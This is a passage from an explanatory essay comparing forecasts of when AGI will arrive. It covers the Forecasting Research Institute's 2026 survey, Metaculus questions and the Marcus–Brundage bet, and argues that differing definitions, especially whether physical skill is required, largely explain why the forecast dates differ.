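In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that:

- can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation;
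- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

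The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median chance of that is 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Her overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so her median date would be about 2057. The Metaculus medians don't assume that AGI arrives this century, so 2057 is the fairer date to compare with 2032.

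The word "every" probably explains much of the delay. An AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers but not the best tenth of psychotherapists would not meet the definition. Metaculus's stronger question includes a robot, but it requires only one physical task, which a company could prepare for. A definition that requires no physical skill can therefore be harder to meet than one that does, if its hardest mental requirement is harder than the other's physical one.

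Forecasts tend to be earlier when the definition of AGI is less demanding. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a definition that required AI only to do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

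| Forecast | Is physical work required? | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, July 2026 | No | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | No | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system, July 2026 | Yes, one model kit | October 2032 |
| *My AI Opinions* | No | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, every task, December 2024 | Yes, all of it | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | No | About 2057 (2050 if AGI arrives before 2100) |
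| AI Impacts, every occupation, December 2024 | Yes, all of it | 2098 |

If the date depended mostly on whether physical skill is required, the forecasts that don't require it would all be near the top of the table. But the table can't show how much each clause of a definition matters, because different people answered in different years, and some groups expect faster progress whatever the definition.

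The institute's experts may be too cautious about desk work. Using METR's measure, they also forecast how long a software task AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel's question also concerns what its members will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2040 but think her colleagues would take another five years to agree that it had arrived. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has had to correct a report on an earlier question of this type.

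### The bet that left out cooking

The bet Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022 included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but his later bet with Miles Brundage does not. Marcus and Brundage explain that they left out physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They kept the other four tasks from 2022, with some changes of wording.

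They agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are at the level of an ordinary adult, two at that of an expert, and four at the limit of what people can do:

- Ordinary adult: follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
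- Expert: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Human limit: write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Considered only as money, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage if his chance of winning, p, satisfies:

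2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p)

That requires p to be above about 91%. Marcus's probability can't be worked out the same way, and the two warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so they mainly risk their reputations as forecasters.

The bet is hard even though it leaves out cooking. Only six tasks are below the limit of human ability, so AI must also do at least two of the last four. Even if it can convert the proofs, it must still produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly anyone could do that, whereas millions can cook dinner in a friend's kitchen. Marcus and Brundage agree that success would be strong evidence of generality, but the bet is a poor guide to when AI will match an ordinary adult.

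### What should a forecaster write down?

Two people can agree about the future of AI and still give different dates if a question leaves its terms open. The definitions of AGI in earlier sections mostly weren't written for forecasting, so anyone who uses one needs to settle at least six points:

- Tasks. "Most", "every" and "eight of these ten" can give very different dates. A question about physical skill should name the job and the surroundings, because a model car on a bench tells us little about a hot pan.
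- Comparison group. The 90th percentile of professionals is a much higher standard than a typical adult. The institute's own post is inconsistent here, since a footnote refers to "top human performance" instead.
- Hardware. The question should say which robots, cameras and other equipment the system may use, and whether people may modify the room or help remotely.
- Reliability. One good dinner in 20 attempts makes an impressive video but not a competent cook. The question needs a number of attempts, a pass rate and a rule for dangerous mistakes.
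- Cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Without a limit, a company could spend a fortune preparing for one test.
- One system or several. Metaculus requires a "unified" system, which, in the wording that Matuschak quotes, must be able to do things like report its progress while it builds the model. But a critic of the weaker question, in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would…*, points out that developers could tune one model to each of the listed tasks. It would count as unified without being general. Adding a task that the developers don't know in advance, as in Andrew Ng's test, would make this much harder.

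Question writers should also specify who decides the outcome and what happens if nobody runs the test. Marcus and Brundage let their judges rule that a task is feasible even if no company has tried it, so a lack of commercial interest in writing obituaries, for example, can't settle the bet. Metaculus's stronger question accepts a credible statement from the developers in place of a demonstration, which is convenient but relies on people with a stake in the answer.

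A forecaster could measure how much a physical skill requirement adds to a forecast by writing two questions that differ only in that requirement. Both could be about when a single AI system will first serve 27 acceptable meals in the 30-home cooking test described earlier. In one version, a person who can't cook follows the system's instructions. In the other, the system controls a robot that a human operator has already used to pass the test. If the same people answered 2028 for the first version and 2034 for the second, they would expect physical control to add six years.
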